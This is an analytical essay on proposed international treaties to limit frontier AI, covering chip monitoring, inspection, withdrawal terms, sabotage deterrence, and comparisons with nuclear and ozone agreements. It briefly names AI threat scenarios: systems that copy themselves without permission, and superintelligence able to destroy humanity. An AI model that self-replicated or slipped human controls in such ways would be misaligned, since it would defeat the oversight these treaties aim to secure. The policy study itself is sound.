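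The United States and China would start the agreement and invite others to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement could not own large chip clusters, which would give them a reason to join, as trade rules did for non-members of the Montreal Protocol. But the Montreal rules covered refrigerants and solvents, while these restrictions would cover a technology that many governments regard as essential to their economies and armed forces.

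The two founders would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Because the council approves surprise inspections, either founder could apparently block one on its own territory. The technical body's director could change the limits alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have had a council of fifteen states decide most matters by majority. MIRI thus moved from a rule that Baruch would have liked to one closer to Gromyko's.

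To compensate, the draft lets each government rely on its own intelligence services and act alone. A party with credible evidence that anyone was working towards superintelligence would normally try sanctions first. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The other parties promise in advance not to treat these actions as aggression. The council would review each action afterwards, though the consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

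A party could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work later. These terms would make the agreement less likely to collapse as other arms treaties have, but they would also make governments reluctant to sign, since leaving would mean giving up most of their AI industry.

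Some researchers who support an international agreement think a long halt would be a mistake. They want to study capable models to make them safe, and a ban on research would slow that work too. They also doubt that a halt would last for decades, because a government or company could pull out when circumstances changed.

### MIRI's view of smaller steps

In notes to its earlier draft, MIRI acknowledged that states might prefer smaller steps that let AI research continue but keep the option to stop it. MIRI did not recommend this, because it thought the situation was already out of hand and doubted that the danger would become much clearer in time.

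Scher and colleagues nevertheless describe how governments might build up to the full agreement, though they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. They would also start tracking chips. Next, they would set up secure channels, confidentially tell each other every year where their data centres were, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test inspection methods together before the full agreement took effect.

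The joint tests are the most valuable part of this path, because both governments would find out whether inspection works before their security depended on it. Its weakness is that nothing limits AI development until the fourth stage, and the stages have no dates. The United States and China have so far agreed to build a channel but have made no pledge on cyberattacks, so they have started with part of the second stage.

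### What inspectors could check

Every proposal of this kind relies on monitoring chips, because software is, as MIRI concedes, considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Because so few companies are involved, sales records could show where most chips went. A large data centre also needs heavy power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

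Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and those chips may not be accurately recorded in any sales records. To find them, Scher and colleagues propose using tip-offs from whistleblowers, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward. Once inspectors have found the chips, they must also work out whether someone is running an existing model, which is allowed, or training a new one. At first, this would require continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the number of visits, but a determined government could defeat any that engineers have built so far.

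Limits on research would be the hardest to verify. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and describes this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The draft leaves chips with their owners and relies on inspectors to monitor them, an approach that Acheson's consultants rejected in 1946, partly because they doubted that inspectors could keep track of scientists. It may work better for chips than it would have for uranium plants, since inspectors could watch every large cluster continuously. But the consultants' objection still applies to algorithms, because a researcher can work out a better one without a large cluster.

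### Proposals that start with an authority

Other campaigners want something closer to the 1946 design. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, founded by the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi, wants a global organisation made up of a safety agency to set and enforce standards, a public laboratory to develop safe AI, and an agency for computer security (Guerreschi, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*).

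The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI initially wanted to change how states write treaties. A 2024 proposal, *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, called for an assembly in which no state would have a veto, modelled on the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, argued that the world could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to obey strict rules they had not helped to write. A later fundraising appeal instead seeks a treaty led by the two countries. Guerreschi now writes that the decision "is all in the hands of two men," and the appeal targets about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump.

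Guerreschi and MIRI both replaced majority rule at the founding with a bargain between the two strongest states. This is more realistic, but it does not answer Guerreschi's earlier objection. A government that had no say in the rules might well resent its rivals inspecting its chips.

A still more centralised plan would put most of the computing power used for frontier AI under one international organisation, in a few remote sites. The organisation would develop AI there and lend it to member states for approved uses. If the organisation misbehaved, a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch the chips off, and states with the means could bomb the sites as a last resort. Its advocates would begin with a coalition of European countries. To press the United States and China to join, the coalition would announce roughly what AI development it would regard as a threat.

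They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as proof that governments can create a strong authority quickly. France proposed it in May 1950, and it was operating by August 1952. But the six founders all relied on American protection against the Soviet Union, and none of them was the world's leading power. France also did not threaten the others into joining, whereas a European threat against American data centres could just as easily end cooperation as start it.

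### Designs that begin with a temporary or partial step

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an unusual order in which the parties would accept a compute threshold immediately. They would also found an organisation and give it five years to propose the conditions for raising the threshold. Finke assumes the parties are the NATO countries and China. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre.

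Finke's proposal reverses the order of the ozone treaties, which began without limits. He argues that governments could wait then because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. He therefore puts the limits first and leaves the exit conditions for later, when researchers will know more.

He acknowledges that the exit conditions will be hard to write. A panel of experts could declare AI safe enough, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent the panel's power. The parties could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause one. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but companies might spend the five years preparing to race as soon as the limits end.

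The sunset clause also gives a government that wants to resume development the stronger position when the five years end. Under Finke's design, the limits lapse unless the parties reach a new agreement, so that government only has to refuse every proposal. MIRI's design keeps the limits in place unless the parties agree to change them. A government that is unsure about the danger will find Finke's version easier to sign because the limits lapse by default.

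In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The exchange looks like an example of Osgood's strategy, in which one side makes a concession and invites a response. Admitting outside evaluators exposes a company's secrets and mistakes, so it is more informative than a statement of principles. However, it doesn't show the Chinese government what the American government is doing, or vice versa.

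The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, already has a treaty on AI. The treaty, a framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and sets no limit on how capable a system may be. Like the 1985 Vienna Convention, it requires little at the outset and provides for regular meetings. But in 1985 governments also asked for talks on a protocol within two years, and the AI convention sets no such target for limits on capability.

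In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust means of enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. By late November 2026 the United States and China had not accepted any such agreement. Their one comparable promise, on the decision to use nuclear weapons, was a year old when the campaign began and has no means of enforcement. The deadline may have helped to focus attention, but the campaigners had no way to make governments meet it. Non-nuclear states had more leverage in 1995 because they could refuse to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

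### Whether the rules must come before the talks

Some advocates of an AI treaty reject the common objection that nobody knows what its technical rules would be. Governments usually start trade talks with a shared wish for more trade and find out during the negotiations what each will give up. They also signed a series of nuclear treaties without a master plan. On this view, a shared goal and the possibility of verification are what matter at the start. Advocates contrast these cases with the pandemic treaty that leaders proposed in 2021. Governments never agreed on its purpose, and the result leaves each of them in control of its own health policy.

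The best reply is that a shared goal can hide disagreements over details that decide the outcome. In December 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for a ban on atomic weapons and for inspection, but got no further. In 1963 both said they wanted to end all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about whether inspectors should make three visits a year or seven.

A pledge of "no unsafe superintelligence" could prove even emptier than one of "no atomic weapons", since governments would at least have recognised a bomb. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft uses compute thresholds instead. Negotiators can begin without a complete text, but they need to find out early whether each side would accept inspectors, because a refusal would rule out most of the treaties described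 here.

### What a promise not to attack would cover

A non-aggression pledge for AI could mean either a promise not to attack each other with AI or a promise not to attack each other's AI data centres.

The no-first-use pledge in MIRI's first stage would be easy to sign but hard to verify. Investigators who find a hospital's computers disabled may not be able to tell whether AI or a team of people did it or, if it was AI, whether it acted on orders. A government could also keep the promise while hiding malicious code in its rival's power grid for later use, just as parties to the Geneva Protocol could stockpile gas. The pledge might still be useful in a crisis, because a government that wanted to calm its rival could cite it and offer to help investigate.

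A promise not to attack data centres would have a precedent in the December 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when they were close to war. An AI agreement could begin with the same kind of list, which would give inspectors a starting point if they came later. But the list would also identify targets for each side's air force, a risk that Soviet officials had good reason to worry about with Baruch's uranium survey.

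This promise would conflict with several other proposals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. If one tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and in the end perhaps by attacking data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. It works only if the data centres stay vulnerable and the threat is believable, so a government that promised never to attack them would give up its deterrent. The promise would also remove the MIRI draft's final means of enforcement.

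People who worry mainly about war between the United States and China should welcome a promise that removes a reason to strike first, but those more worried about superintelligence should be wary of it, since it would protect both countries' projects while they raced.

Negotiators could try to satisfy both by protecting only data centres that their owners had declared and opened to inspection. Owners would then have a reason to declare their sites, and a secret project would remain a legitimate target. But this promise could not be the first step, because it would need inspectors from the day it took effect.

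### How much could change between two steps

A slow sequence of treaties is riskier if the technology changes quickly. A common measure of AI progress, developed by the American research group METR, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that this kind of measure was doubling about every four months.

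At that rate, there would be 6 doublings in two years and 15 in five. The table below also includes a trend reported by Scher and colleagues: the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 3 each year. They report that a safe limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast. The calculations assume that both trends continue unchanged.

| Gap between steps | Increase in task length | Increase in training efficiency | Unmonitored cluster that would be as safe as 16 H100s today |
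|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64 times | 9 times | about 2 H100s |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 243 times | less than a tenth of one H100 |

These figures are extrapolations, not forecasts. If the best systems can now do 16-hour tasks, in two years they would do tasks that take about half a working year, and in five years tasks that take more than 260 working years, which is too long for anyone to test. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Most of its tasks involve software, and success half the time is not good enough for many jobs. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025, the five-year increase would be about 380-fold. Shortages of chips, power or money could slow progress further, and a breakthrough could speed it up.

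The efficiency figures are more modest, but they imply a more definite problem for inspectors. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. If governments waited five years before restricting research, a limit as strict as today's would cover ordinary home computers. Finke's agreement would have the same problem, because its compute threshold would stay fixed for five years while algorithms improved. He accepts that AI would keep advancing below the threshold.

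Starting small and starting with an institution could both take years. Even the ozone negotiators, who were unusually quick, took thirty months to get from a framework to limits, and governments could easily spend longer than that negotiating the whole MIRI agreement. The choice therefore depends less on speed than on whether the first step slows the technology while diplomats negotiate the second. A compute threshold would slow it somewhat, unlike a hotline.

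### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

Nearly all these designs borrow from nuclear treaties. Bayer (2025) considers the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency only partly valid, because AI development is decentralised and fast. Even Guerreschi's coalition, which takes its name from a nuclear plan, expected the spread of dangerous AI to be much harder to prevent than the spread of nuclear weapons.

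Unlike plutonium, a trained AI model can be copied, so a thief can take it and leave the original in place. Controls on training therefore work only before anyone has trained a dangerous system. After that, governments would also have to control who runs it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

Private companies develop AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of customers, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons, which had no consumer market. Governments asked to limit AI would therefore face opposition from companies and voters as well as the military, which would make the negotiations more like those on climate than those on the nuclear test ban.

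Defenders of the comparison can point out that chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, because uranium is found in many countries but only a few factories can make the best chips. This advantage may not last. China is trying to build its own supply, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given capability by about two thirds each year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate.

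The most serious difference is how much failure an agreement can tolerate. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, yet most people count the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success because there could have been many more nuclear states. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their agreement would have to work every time, which no arms treaty has done. The nuclear precedents show that states can set up such controls, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, those precedents give little reason to expect that the controls would be good enough. An imperfect agreement might still be worth having if they have overestimated the danger, as it was with nuclear weapons.
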